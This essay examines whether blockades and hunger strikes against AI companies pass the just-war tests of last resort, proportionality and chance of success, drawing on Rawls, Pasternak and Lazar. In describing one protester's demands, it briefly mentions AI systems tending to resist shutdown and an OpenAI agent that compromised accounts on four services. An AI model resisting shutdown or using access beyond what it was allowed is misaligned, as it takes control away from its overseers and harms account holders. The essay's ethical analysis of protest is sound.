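# Last resort, proportionality and chance of success as tests for disruptive protest against AI development

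## The protests and the case made for them

Since 2024, activists who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or disempower humanity have chained an office door, sat down in entrances and held hunger strikes outside the companies that build it. Most of these protests were in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and the crowds were small. The blockades are disruptive protest, meaning nonviolent protest that deliberately interferes with other people's activity, usually in breach of the law. Philosophers call it civil disobedience when people break the law openly and conscientiously to change a law, a policy or an institution's conduct. To judge when a person may do harm to prevent a greater harm, philosophers of war and self-defence use three tests, among others: last resort, proportionality and chance of success. Applying these tests to the protests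 requires knowing what the protesters did, whom they obstructed and what they thought they were preventing.

### The argument in four premises

Frontier laboratories are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform humans at essentially all intellectual tasks, which nobody has built yet. Recursive self-improvement, "RSI" on the placards, means AI systems designing and training their successors, so that each advance can speed up the next. Protesters fear it could lead from a very capable system to a superintelligence before anyone had time to react.

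With those terms in place, the organisers' case runs as follows:

1. Frontier laboratories are trying to build superintelligence.
2. Nobody can reliably control a superintelligence.
3. The result could be human extinction.
4. Governments are not stopping the laboratories.

From this the organisers conclude that ordinary people have to get the work stopped.

For the first premise, the protesters rely heavily on the companies' own words. Stop AI, the group behind the OpenAI blockade, argues in its published proposal that San Francisco's AI companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI more intelligent and economically productive than any one human across all domains. It expects such a system to turn quickly into superintelligence. The protesters can now also point to more recent statements from Anthropic. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is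 Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that the company disclosed, in the filing for its 2026 share offering, that its technology had passed a threshold that calls for precautions against recursive self-improvement. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), Anthropic had reported in June that its model Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, though humans were still better at choosing which experiment to run. Anthropic says recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", a line that KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) quotes from the company's website.

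The second premise has a weaker and a stronger version, which explains why groups with the same fear make different demands. ControlAI, a campaign group that works through legislators, holds that no method exists for containing or controlling a superintelligence, and that superintelligence could arrive before 2030. If true, this weaker claim supports a halt until someone finds a method, which might still happen. Stop AI makes the stronger claim that no experiment could ever show that such a system will stay safe forever, and concludes that nobody should ever build one. It needs the stronger claim because it wants a permanent ban.

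The third premise asserts a possibility, and the protesters again quote their targets to support it. Wynd Kaufmyn, a Stop AI organiser, cited the remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the worst case is "lights out for all of us" (Gazetteer SF, *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Anthropic told prospective investors that advanced AI without proper guardrails could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Pho, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026). So the companies accept that the danger is real, but how large it is remains open. "Could" is true whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in two, and much of the moral verdict depends on where in that range the probability lies.

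The fourth premise is political. Stop AI calls the US government "tyrannical" for refusing to protect people from AI, but says it would prefer friendly relations with officials. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, made the point more mildly at a protest in November 2026. He told The San Francisco Focal that the next step is for governments to ban companies from developing a technology that the companies themselves call a grave danger (*Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day*, 2026).

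Even if all four premises are true, they show only that somebody must stop the development of AI. The argument must also show that a particular act, such as chaining a door, is a permissible way of trying. Stop AI offers several reasons for taking this further step. It claims that a small group that repeatedly barricaded offices and data centres could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence. It also hopes to bring 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from research on movements against governments, and it credits the British group Just Stop Oil with having won a halt to new oil and gas licences by similar tactics. It adds that activists lose little by acting too early if dangerous AI is five years away, but lose everything by waiting if it is only a year or two away. Stop AI concedes that peaceful lawbreaking might fail too, but thinks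 that people who otherwise expect to be killed should try it anyway.

The protesters and their defenders rule out violence. Stop AI promises never to use violence and to condemn anyone who does, though San Francisco police warned in 2025 that one of its members was a potentially violent threat to OpenAI.

Not all of the group's organisers expect a blockade to achieve as much as the proposal suggests. Before a sit-in planned for OpenAI's entrance gate on 21 October 2024, one of them wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that a small group could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention to the companies' recklessness, but that many communities would then have to act together to stop AI development. On this view, a blockade succeeds if people notice it, even if OpenAI does not lose a day's work.

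### What the protesters did

On Saturday, 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices on Third Street in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, OpenAI called the emergency number to have the protesters removed, and police told them that they were on private property but could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, the officers cited them, and someone cut the chain. A jury later convicted one of the protesters, Kaufmyn. The police offer is awkward for the protesters, because on the sidewalk they could have given the same message to the same audience without obstructing the door.

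Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, turned to a hunger strike on 1 September 2025. He set up a sign and a folding chair outside Anthropic's building on Howard Street and took only electrolytes and vitamins, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). "We are in an emergency", he wrote in a statement posted as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, in which he asked readers to take seriously the experts who warn that extremely powerful AI threatens life on Earth. He wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk and call for an end to the technology's development. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he told Gazetteer SF, his "body was beginning to shut down". His fast inspired another outside Google DeepMind's London office.

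A hunger strike does not block anyone's way and need not break any law, so strictly speaking it is not disruptive protest. It physically harms the person fasting and puts pressure on the company through publicity and conscience. It belongs with the blockades because the same people use both for the same ends, and because the chance-of-success problem is especially stark when a fast has little prospect of persuading anyone.

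On 10 August 2026, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, where OpenAI has a lobbying office, and unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future". After two hours police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). The organisers were the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, which opposes AI companies. They demanded that politicians "Dump Big Tech", and a student organiser, Raya Gupta, spoke of jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections bought by technology companies. Her case did not include extinction, so the four premises don't help in judging this protest. The harms it opposed are smaller than extinction, though some are easier to establish. By sitting in the lobby, the students obstructed anyone passing through the building, including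 people who did not work for OpenAI.

The largest of the blockades took place on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading in the biggest public offering on record. More than 100 people gathered outside the company's headquarters at 500 Howard Street, and around noon dozens of them sat or stood in the doorway. The San Francisco Focal reported that private guards asked them to leave, that they stayed, and that police made arrests at about 2:30 p.m. Pho counted four people, including Reichstadter, in handcuffs for blocking the lobby doors. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four would get a ticket and a court date and be released. The people held up were those who wanted to use the front doors during those two and a half hours, and the guards and officers who had to deal with the crowd.

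The protesters mainly demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, and they wanted lawmakers to regulate the whole industry. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who was blocking the entrance, said Anthropic was the company closest to recursive self-improvement, which called for "nonviolent direct action at the location of the crime". The speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". On the same day, police in New York arrested at least four people who tried to block the door of the Nasdaq exchange. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, attributes that separate action to a group called Stop Funding Billionaires, whose complaints concerned workers' retirement savings. Some protesters there also objected to the military use of Anthropic's models.

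Four days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began posting daily updates from a hunger strike outside the same building. He published eight conditions, listed by TechSpot, and promised to stop if any one of them was met. Anthropic could meet the easiest on its own by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. The warning would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all tend to acquire resources and resist being shut down. It would also have to mention an incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts on four services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A second condition would require Anthropic to halt all AI research, development and training and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Two more depend on governments. One is the ratification of a treaty that halts AI research, and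 the other is an executive order in California or Washington that halts recursive self-improvement domestically.

Callender's other four conditions for stopping do not involve concessions: he would stop if he found a better use for his time, if someone produced a credible new framework for how agents make decisions, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if his health fell below limits he had set in advance. Davis reported that a second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast, and that several supporters sat with him on Thanksgiving at a table laid with empty plates. Callender has said that he could last 40 days or more, and that if Anthropic puts up the warning he will take the same demand to OpenAI. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reported that he was on his tenth day without food on 2 December. By 5 December, no report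 had appeared that he had stopped.

### The groups that keep to the law

Most organised opposition to the AI race has broken no law. On 11 July 2026 hundreds of people met outside OpenAI's headquarters and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind behind a banner reading "Stop the AI Race" (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). The crowd was several times the size of the November blockade, and far larger than the group of about 20 Stop AI members at a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. In March nearly 200 people had rallied outside Anthropic to ask Amodei to commit publicly to a pause. One of the organisers, Michaël Trazzi, told reporters that AI able to automate AI research could lead to human extinction, according to Futurism. The blockaders reasoned the same way, and Trazzi had himself been the hunger striker at Google DeepMind.

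PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI systems. Its code of conduct requires every protester to obey "all applicable local, regional, and national laws" and to follow police instructions unless these conflict with the protester's rights or safety. Participants must report to the organisers or the authorities anyone they see breaking the code. These rules would have required the Third Street protesters to leave the door unchained, or at the latest to move to the sidewalk when the police asked. PauseAI UK, the British branch, reports that about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in February 2026, and that its volunteers have met members of the European Parliament.

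ControlAI focuses almost entirely on lawmakers. Its *How to Help* proposes designing policies against superintelligence and its precursors, then persuading governments to adopt them. The policies in its *The Direct Institutional Plan* include bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on automated AI research, and a licensing system for advanced AI. The group says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials in the United States. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that the group's staff had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026.

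Stop AI knows of this route but has chosen civil disobedience. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) contrasts its open preference for such action with the older habit in AI safety circles of working from the inside, with laboratories, think tanks and governments. The two camps overlap more than their rules suggest. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, testified at Canadian parliamentary hearings that ControlAI helped bring about. He also spoke to the crowd outside Anthropic on the day of the blockade and has urged people to take immediate, direct, nonviolent action.

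What chiefly separates a ControlAI volunteer writing to a senator from a Stop AI member sitting in a doorway, then, is a judgement about means. Both accept something close to the four premises. The three tests examine that judgement:

- **Last resort:** a harmful act is justified only if no less harmful means with a reasonable chance of achieving the aim remains.
- **Proportionality:** the harm the act does must not be excessive in relation to the harm it can be expected to prevent.
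- **Chance of success:** the act must have a reasonable prospect of achieving its aim.

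## Where the three tests come from and whether they fit protest

Last resort, proportionality and chance of success come from just-war theory. Its followers hold, against pacifists, that some wars are justified and, against "realists", that morality applies to war at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists six traditional conditions for going to war, and these tests are three of them. The other three are:

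- Just cause: the war is an attempt to avert the right kind of injury, such as an invasion or a massacre.
- Legitimate authority: whoever wages the war has the standing to do so, which in practice has usually meant a state.
- Right intention: the just cause is the real aim and not an excuse.

Hurka (2014), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, calls last resort, proportionality and chance of success "consequence conditions" because whether a war meets them depends on its consequences. The other conditions for a just war concern its purpose and the people who wage it. The consequence conditions also apply to protest because they aren't specific to war. Harm is bad, so anyone who causes it needs some good that justifies that much harm. In self-defence, for instance, killing an attacker to save one's own life is proportionate, but it is unnecessary, and therefore wrong, if knocking the attacker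 out would be enough.

The listed conditions still have some bearing on protest. Just cause helps determine which benefits count. Hurka argues that soldiers' pleasure in combat, or a boost to the economy, cannot help to justify a war. By the same reasoning, the comradeship of a sit-in cannot help to justify blocking a door, except to the extent that it helps avert the danger. Legitimate authority underlies the complaint that private citizens have no right to overrule a democracy. Right intention matters least, and the encyclopedia's entry on war questions whether it matters at all.

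### From war to the street

The political philosopher Avia Pasternak applied the tests for war to protest in *Political Rioting* (2018). She discussed riots such as those in Baltimore in 2015, after the police killing of Freddie Gray, and treated them as harm that people inflict to end an attack on themselves. She therefore held rioters to the constraints of necessity, success and proportionality, and argued that rioters could meet these constraints in conditions close to those of some existing democracies. A column in The Japan Times (2020) used her framework to assess the riots that followed the killing of George Floyd.

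Pasternak now speaks of "protective" harm where others would say "defensive". Pasternak (2026) explains in *Three Readings of Violent Protests* that writers on self-defence usually think of a direct and imminent attack, such as a gunman taking aim. Rioters are responding to past attacks and the policies behind them, and they want to prevent the next attack. Their violence can do this by drawing public attention, which may become electoral pressure, or by imposing burdens until policymakers give way. Stop AI's organisers have hoped to succeed through both public attention and such burdens.

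Pasternak's account fits the AI protesters imperfectly, though, because she writes about oppressed citizens facing serious injustice from their own state. She assumes that mass incarceration, voter suppression and gerrymandering leave them without ready access to effective peaceful politics. Few of the AI protesters could claim to be in that position, and ControlAI's staff have briefed hundreds of lawmakers. Carnes (2024) would extend her permission to riot to privileged citizens who join the oppressed, because their help is sometimes necessary and often improves the chances of success, but that still requires an oppressed group to join. The AI protesters have a stronger argument because they count themselves among the potential victims. If the danger is real, they can appeal directly to the defence of themselves and others, and use Pasternak's account as a model of how to apply the tests.

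She also concedes that violent protest may be "hardly ever justified, at least in liberal democracies", partly because Erica Chenoweth, who studies civil resistance, has argued that nonviolent campaigns are much better at changing regimes. This counts against riots but has little bearing on sit-ins.

Pasternak extended the argument in a 2025 book, *No Justice, No Peace*. In a review in *Mind*, Lim (2025) objects that Pasternak builds the justice of the cause into her definition of violent protest. Early suffragettes and anti-slavery activists, whose causes few people yet recognised, would then count as ordinary criminals. People who protest against a danger still in dispute face the same difficulty. It is better to define protest by what people do and use the tests to judge the merits of the cause.

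In *Why Is There No Just Riot Theory?*, the political theorist Jonathan Havercroft (2021) found that theorists had worked out when war, revolution and civil disobedience are justified but had written very little on riots. He thinks this is because rioters act outside four institutions that theorists tend to defend: organised political groups, the state's monopoly on violence, the law and parliament. Since theorists already accept exceptions to each of the four, he sees no reason in principle why a riot could not be just. He proposes eleven criteria, including whether the rioters' actions are proportionate and whether their targets are a cause of the injustice. His counterpart to last resort is whether parliament has systematically ignored or blocked the group's attempts at redress. None of the criteria concerns the chance of success. He means them mainly for judging a riot afterwards, whereas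 someone deciding whether to join a disruptive protest needs guidance beforehand.

In *The moral limits of violence in political resistance*, Joseph Chan asks how far just cause and the three tests can guide people in an "uncivil (but unarmed)" movement whose course nobody can foresee. He keeps all four principles but loosens two of them. He thinks a reasonable prospect of success has very limited relevance in such an open-ended struggle, and he takes proportionality to forbid excess but not to require an exact match between harm and threat.

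### The transfer argument

These writers rely on an argument that applies to blockades as much as to riots:

1. People who harm others in order to avert a wrong must satisfy last resort, proportionality and chance of success.
2. Disruptive protest harms others.
3. Therefore disruptive protest must satisfy last resort, proportionality and chance of success.

The conclusion is only that a protest must pass the tests to be justified. It leaves open whether a protest that passes might be wrong for some other reason.

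The claim that disruption harms others is more obviously true of a riot than of a sit-in. When blockaders obstructed Anthropic's front doors on 19 November 2026, the people who wanted to use them lost at most part of an afternoon, which is a small harm but a deliberate one. Elliot Callender's hunger strike physically harms only him, so the argument applies to it only if moral pressure on a company counts as harming the company. The tests also cannot apply at full strength to every inconvenience. A permitted march holds up traffic too, and hardly anyone thinks that people may march only when all else has failed.

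This leads to the complaint that tests designed for killing are far too strict for blocking a door. Philosophers of war concentrate on killing because it is the gravest harm, and according to the entry on war, whatever justifies killing will probably justify lesser wrongs. Havercroft similarly argues that whatever would justify a revolution would justify a riot. A sit-in that met the standard for starting a war would certainly be permissible, but one that fell short might be permissible too.

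The usual reply is that the tests become stricter as the harm grows. Proportionality does this by nature, since a small harm needs only a small expected good to outweigh it. Last resort behaves similarly once it takes each option's chance of success into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a victim who can either kill an attacker, with a 90% chance of surviving, or break the attacker's arm, with a 10% chance. Killing seems necessary there. If breaking the arm offered a 70% chance, killing might no longer be permissible, because a somewhat better chance of survival might not justify a death. Choosing a lawful rally over a sit-in spares other people only a few hours' obstruction, so even a slight advantage in effectiveness could justify the sit-in.

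Even a protest that does very little harm fails the last resort test if a gentler one would work just as well. So if the Stop AI members on Third Street could have achieved as much from the sidewalk, they were not justified in blocking the door.

The sliding scale has a further problem when applied to a campaign. A single sit-in does little harm, but Stop AI's hope of halting the industry rests on repeated barricades of offices and data centres, which would do much more. Protesters cannot weigh the harm of one sit-in against the whole campaign's chance of success. Theorists of war faced a related problem when they wrote separate rules for limited force, such as a drone strike or a temporary no-fly zone. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, describes the guiding principle of one such account as a presumption against escalation. Anyone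 who applies the scale's more lenient standard to a blockade should likewise count the risk that it will escalate.

Another objection concerns the word "wrong" in the argument's first premise, since a frontier laboratory makes a risky product and is not attacking anyone. Hurka reports that most versions of just-war theory forbid a country to go to war merely because another has weapons that it is likely to use aggressively one day. Even Pasternak's protective harm responds to attacks that have already happened, whereas the catastrophe the AI protesters fear has not happened yet.

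Philosophers of self-defence disagree about whether creating a risk can make someone a legitimate target. Their standard case is a careful driver who, through no fault of her own, loses control of a well-maintained car and is about to kill a pedestrian. Jeff McMahan holds that she is liable to defensive force, meaning that she has lost her right against it, because she chose an activity she knew to be risky. Jonathan Quong disagrees, arguing that careful driving benefits everyone enough to be a justified practice, so nobody has a right that others refrain from it. If Quong is right, the case for targeting AI companies depends largely on whether building frontier AI resembles careful driving. The companies can point to the benefits of their products and the precautions they take. The protesters can answer that no ordinary driver puts all of humanity at risk, and that the companies themselves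 have called the danger existential.

The transfer argument does not depend on the protesters winning that dispute. The usual example of harming someone for the greater good is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. Many people think the bystander may divert it, though nobody is attacking anybody, so people may do harm to avert a threat that is not an attack. The person on the side track keeps all his rights, so the good must be much greater than the harm. If the laboratories are doing nothing wrong, the protesters still have to pass the tests, and the proportionality test is stricter.

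The remaining objection is that breaking the law in a democracy needs a separate justification, which tests about harm don't provide. Citizens of a legitimate state are supposed to settle their disagreements by argument and voting. If one group may obstruct its opponents whenever it judges that its actions pass the tests, so may every other group. The liberal philosopher John Rawls set special conditions for civil disobedience for similar reasons.

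Havercroft responds that every major theory of the duty to obey the law allows exceptions. Flanigan, in *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest*, adds that a right to resist wrongful treatment by the state is compatible with a general duty to obey, provided the law gives people real but not always decisive reasons to comply. On such a view, breaking the law counts as one more harm to be weighed. The entry on war treats unauthorised war the same way, as an additional wrong that the good achieved must also outweigh.

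That reply will satisfy people who think other considerations can outweigh democratic authority, but not those who think the duty to obey rules out such weighing by individuals. On the second view, a protester must pass the three tests and also show that the case falls under a recognised exception. The transfer argument holds either way, since its conclusion is only that the tests are necessary.

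### How the tests relate

Proportionality compares an act with doing nothing. Last resort compares it with the alternatives. Suppose that B is the good an act can be expected to do and H the harm it can be expected to cause, with each kind of harm given its proper moral weight. For a protest against AI,

B = (fall in the probability of catastrophe because of the protest) × (badness of the catastrophe).

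An act is proportionate if B exceeds H by enough. It is a last resort if no alternative has a higher B − H. The chance of success is part of B, so it affects the results of both tests.

A sit-in might have a benefit of 30 and a harm of 10, in arbitrary units, while a rally has a benefit of 25 and a harm of 1. The sit-in's net value of 20 makes it better than doing nothing, but it fails the last-resort test because the rally's net value is 24. If officials ignored rallies, so that the rally's benefit fell to 5, the sit-in would pass both the last-resort and proportionality tests. If the sit-in instead did 40 units of harm, it would be disproportionate even if nothing else could achieve as much.

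The moral weighting matters because the least harmful option is not always the right one. In McMahan's example, a victim can either break an attacker's arm or injure an innocent bystander less seriously. The victim should break the arm, since only the attacker is liable to be harmed.

Hurka treats last resort and proportionality as independent, since an act can be the only way to achieve some good and still do too much harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war favors counting doing nothing as one of the alternatives. A disproportionate act is then worse than an available alternative, so it fails the last resort test too. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to War*, the two tests become the same question when submission is the only alternative to fighting. The two approaches differ mostly in how they organize the tests. Under either one, protesters who say that every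 lawful channel has failed would still have to show that their blockade did more good than harm, even if they could prove that they had nothing else left to try.

Hurka restricts what counts as "doing nothing". The act should be compared with something the agent could permissibly have done, not simply with what the agent would otherwise have done. A man who would have burned down a data centre cannot justify chaining its doors by pointing out that the fire would have been worse.

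Chance of success may not be a separate test. Hurka treats it as part of proportionality, because the destruction caused by a war with little or no chance of achieving its goods is out of proportion to the expected benefits. The entry on war likewise treats an act's prospects of success as irrelevant once the act is both necessary and proportionate. Flanigan finds a similar requirement in necessity, which he reads as setting a minimum on force as well as a maximum, because force too weak to avert the threat does harm to no purpose. A blockade could therefore fail the necessity test by being too weak, but that would not justify a more drastic act, which would have to pass the tests itself.

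The case for testing the chance of success separately is that very high stakes can make a nearly hopeless act look proportionate. Proportionality rules out an act with a tiny chance of success when the stakes are modest, because the expected benefit is also tiny. But if the stakes are human extinction, even a tiny chance can produce an enormous expected benefit, so almost any blockade passes. Requiring a minimum chance of success would prevent this. Just-war writers since the sixteenth century have wanted a safeguard against pointless destruction, though Renic notes that critics dispute both what counts as success and whether some hopeless struggles are worth waging anyway. Hurka's account is simpler, because low odds matter only when they leave harm without enough expected benefit to justify it. Still, the odds deserve separate attention here because the size of the catastrophe can easily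 obscure them.

### Judging by the evidence

Protesters have to apply the tests before they know what will happen. Chan and Pasternak therefore use an evidence-relative standard, under which an act is permissible if it passes the tests on the evidence the agent had or should have had, even if things turn out badly. The entry on self-defence gives the example of a victim who uses force against an attacker, unaware that a hidden trapdoor offered a way out. The trapdoor does not make the force unnecessary, because the victim had no reason to suspect it was there. Similarly, if AI turns out to be safe, that alone will not show that the people who blocked doors in 2026 acted wrongly, and a disaster would not show that someone whose fears rested on a guess acted rightly.

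When an act is permissible in the evidence-relative sense, other people may still resist it. In one case philosophers discuss, a homeowner reasonably mistakes an innocent visitor for his twin, an escaped murderer, and takes aim at him. She is not to blame for the mistake, yet many think the visitor may defend himself. Likewise, a protester and the guard who removes her may both be acting permissibly, given the evidence each has.

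Lim thinks that Pasternak's version of the standard may be too easy to meet. Pasternak does not expect rioters to make complex calculations in the heat of the moment, and allows them to rely on common sense and some historical experience. If nearly every rioter can meet that requirement, Lim argues, it can't separate justified protesters from criminals, as she wants it to. He also worries that a serious demand for evidence would forbid starting a riot at all, because someone who starts one cannot know how many people will join in or what they will do. Chan favours a fairly lenient standard that gives protesters "a wide margin of appreciation", partly because strict rules favour the strong.

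Planned blockades avoid much of this difficulty. Pasternak is lenient towards rioters because riots are spontaneous and injustice has left rioters few resources for planning. Stop AI published its reasons for the October 2024 sit-in beforehand, and the blockade of Anthropic took place on the day of a share offering. A small group committed to nonviolence can predict its own conduct fairly well. It also has time to read its critics, learn whether similar tactics have worked and consider whether protesting on the sidewalk would be enough. "Should have had" therefore requires much more of these protesters than of someone caught up in a riot. Sincere fear of extinction is not enough to meet the standard. Stop AI also needs evidence for its claim that a small group could "very easily" halt the development of artificial general intelligence, and its organisers had time to look for that evidence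 before acting.

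## What last resort requires

The words "last resort" suggest that protesters must try each lawful means in turn and may chain a door only after all of them have failed. Philosophers of self-defence instead compare the options open at the moment of acting. The same blockade can pass one test and fail the other, so people who claim that theirs was a last resort need to say which test they mean.

### Two readings of the test

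On the sequence reading, people may use disruptive protest only after trying every lawful means without success. On the comparison reading, they may use it only if none of the less harmful means now has a comparable chance of achieving the aim. Parkin (2016), in *Non-violent Resistance and Last Resort*, draws a similar distinction for war. Under a "chronological" test, a state must actually have tried the alternatives, while under a "systematic" test it must have considered them properly and seriously. He adopts the systematic test, which he thinks is closer to the general view.

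Suppose a factory is poisoning a town's well, and only the mayor, who owns the factory, can close it. Nobody has petitioned him. The sequence reading requires the residents to petition him before they block the factory gate, while the comparison reading allows them to block it at once because a petition has almost no chance of working.

Now suppose the residents have petitioned, sued and marched for years without result, and the town has just elected a new mayor who promised to close the factory. The sequence reading permits a blockade because the residents have tried everything, but the comparison reading forbids it because a letter to the new mayor would probably work.

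Taken literally, the sequence reading would rule out disruption forever. *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* quotes the just-war theorist Michael Walzer's objection that "we can never reach lastness", because there is always something else to do. On the comparison reading, past attempts still matter as evidence of what further attempts would achieve. Ten ignored petitions are a good reason to expect little from an eleventh, unless something has changed.

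### Rawls's version

The best-known statement of last resort for protest combines the two readings. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), sets three conditions for civil disobedience in a democracy. The protesters must oppose a substantial and clear injustice. Normal political appeals must have failed. If other groups have equally good cases, the protesters must take care that the groups' combined protests do not break down respect for the law.

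Rawls's second condition is that people have already appealed to the majority in good faith. The political parties have been indifferent, and legal demonstrations and attempts to repeal the law have failed. Rawls does not require people to have "exhausted" legal means, since they can always repeat an appeal and "free speech is always possible". Past attempts need only have shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic", so that people may reasonably think further attempts fruitless.

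Rawls treats even this as only a presumption. If a legislature banned the religion of a weak and defenceless minority, he would not expect the believers to begin with normal political opposition, and he thinks even civil disobedience might be too mild. He also exempts many cases of conscientious refusal, in which a person declines to obey a direct order. A soldier need not carry out an evil command while waiting for an appeal. The people who blocked OpenAI's door cannot use that exemption, because nobody had ordered them to help build AI.

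Rawls wants the appeals to come first because he sees civil disobedience as a way of addressing the majority's sense of justice. He calls it "a final expression of one's case", which implies that the majority has already heard the case.

### Clear injustice and disputed risk

Rawls wrote for a "nearly just" society, and he had in mind wrongs such as denying a minority the vote, which people can recognise without studying the effects of complicated institutions. He preferred to leave disputes over economic policy to ordinary politics, because they depend on speculative theories, statistics and "plain hunch". The dispute over whether anyone could control a superintelligence looks much more like a dispute over economic policy. The protesters may therefore fail Rawls's first condition even if their protest is a last resort.

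Other philosophers disagree about that restriction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, Ronald Dworkin thought anti-nuclear protest could not be justified to the extent that it rested on judgements of policy. Robert Goodin replied that the line between justice and policy is weak, and that protesters should pursue the common good on matters such as climate. In *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, about the defendants in a climate-protest case, Brownlee (2023) also rejects the restriction but keeps the last-resort requirement. She argues that highly constrained and conscientious lawbreaking, undertaken as a last resort to mitigate specific effects of the climate crisis, has as good a claim to vindication as Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat. Protesters against superintelligence, though, cannot point to measured damage as climate protesters can,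 because nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

A disputed risk also makes it harder to tell when an appeal has failed. If a majority denies some citizens the vote and ignores their complaints for years, that is good evidence that more talk will not help. But a legislator who listens to a briefing from ControlAI and concludes that superintelligence is decades away has considered the evidence and disagreed, and better evidence might still change their mind. If protesters could count every such disagreement as proof that the majority would never change its mind, they would meet Rawls's condition whenever they failed to persuade someone.

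The protesters can reply that the companies are clearly doing wrong, even if it is unclear how much, because they are exposing billions of people to a risk of death without their consent. But careful drivers also expose others to a risk of death without their consent, so the reply works only if the risk from AI is much larger or much less justified than the risks people ordinarily accept, which is the point in dispute.

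It is also doubtful that Rawls's conditions apply to the United States at all. Jubb (2019) argues in *Disaggregating political authority* that very few societies today are nearly just by Rawls's demanding criteria, partly because so many favour narrow class interests. Rawls recognises no general duty to obey the law in a society that is not nearly just, so peaceful lawbreaking against injustice there needs no special excuse. Jubb finds this too permissive and thinks a government may have authority in some respects but not in others.

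Even on that permissive view, Jubb notes, protesters may have duties to choose effective means and avoid unnecessary harm. There are therefore two separate reasons for requiring last resort. Respect for democratic law supports something like the sequence reading, though this reason weakens as a society becomes less just. The comparison reading is supported by the wrongness of needless harm, which applies under any government.

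### How much a better chance is worth

The comparison reading depends on what counts as a "comparable" prospect. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar 2012) shows why no fixed rule can settle this, using a choice like the earlier one between killing an attacker and breaking an arm. If the victim had to choose the least harmful option with any chance of success, he would have to try disarming the attacker even if that had only a 0.1 chance of working, which gives too little weight to his life. If he could always choose the option with the best chance, he could shoot her dead for a 0.9 chance of success even if disarming her had a 0.85 chance and would result in only a broken rib, which gives too little weight to her life.

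Lazar concludes that defenders must weigh the extra harm against the extra chance of success. A harmful option is necessary only if, compared with each less harmful one, the extra harm it risks is justified by the extra harm it can be expected to prevent. He illustrates this with options that inflict and avert certain amounts of harm, after giving each person's harm its proper moral weight:

| Choice | Milder option | Harsher option | Extra harm inflicted | Extra harm averted |
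|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | inflicts 10, averts 10 | inflicts 11, averts 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | inflicts 10, averts 10 | inflicts 15, averts 14 | 5 | 4 |

The harsher option fails in both choices. In the second, it does more good than the milder option, but the extra good is smaller than the extra harm.

Lazar compares an option only with less harmful ones, so several options can pass the test at once. Someone who could do more good with a harsher act may still choose a milder, less effective one. The rule that no alternative may have a higher net value, B − H, should therefore apply only to alternatives less harmful than the act. Otherwise a quiet vigil could fail the test merely because a blockade would do more net good.

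Lazar adds that any improvement in the chance of saving lives carries more weight when more lives are at stake. For someone who fears extinction, even a tiny improvement therefore matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rally would lower the probability of extinction by one in a billion and a sit-in would lower it by 1.1 in a billion. With about 8 billion people alive, the rally would save 8 lives on average and the sit-in 8.8. The extra 0.8 of a life easily justifies obstructing a doorway for an afternoon.

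But suppose the sit-in irritates legislators and lowers the probability by only 0.9 in a billion. It now saves 0.8 of a life fewer than the rally and also obstructs people, so it fails the test. High stakes magnify the difference between the two tactics, whichever one works better. Someone who believes that AI poses no danger of extinction will reject the sit-in on either set of figures, because neither event would then avert anything and the sit-in does more harm. Someone who thinks extinction is likely still needs evidence, beyond the size of the danger, that disruption works better than the lawful alternative.

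### Whether to drop the test

Aloyo would remove last resort from the ethics of war altogether. His argument runs:

1. On most accounts of last resort, a state must sometimes choose a peaceful policy that harms more innocent people than a war would.
2. A rule with that result is wrong.
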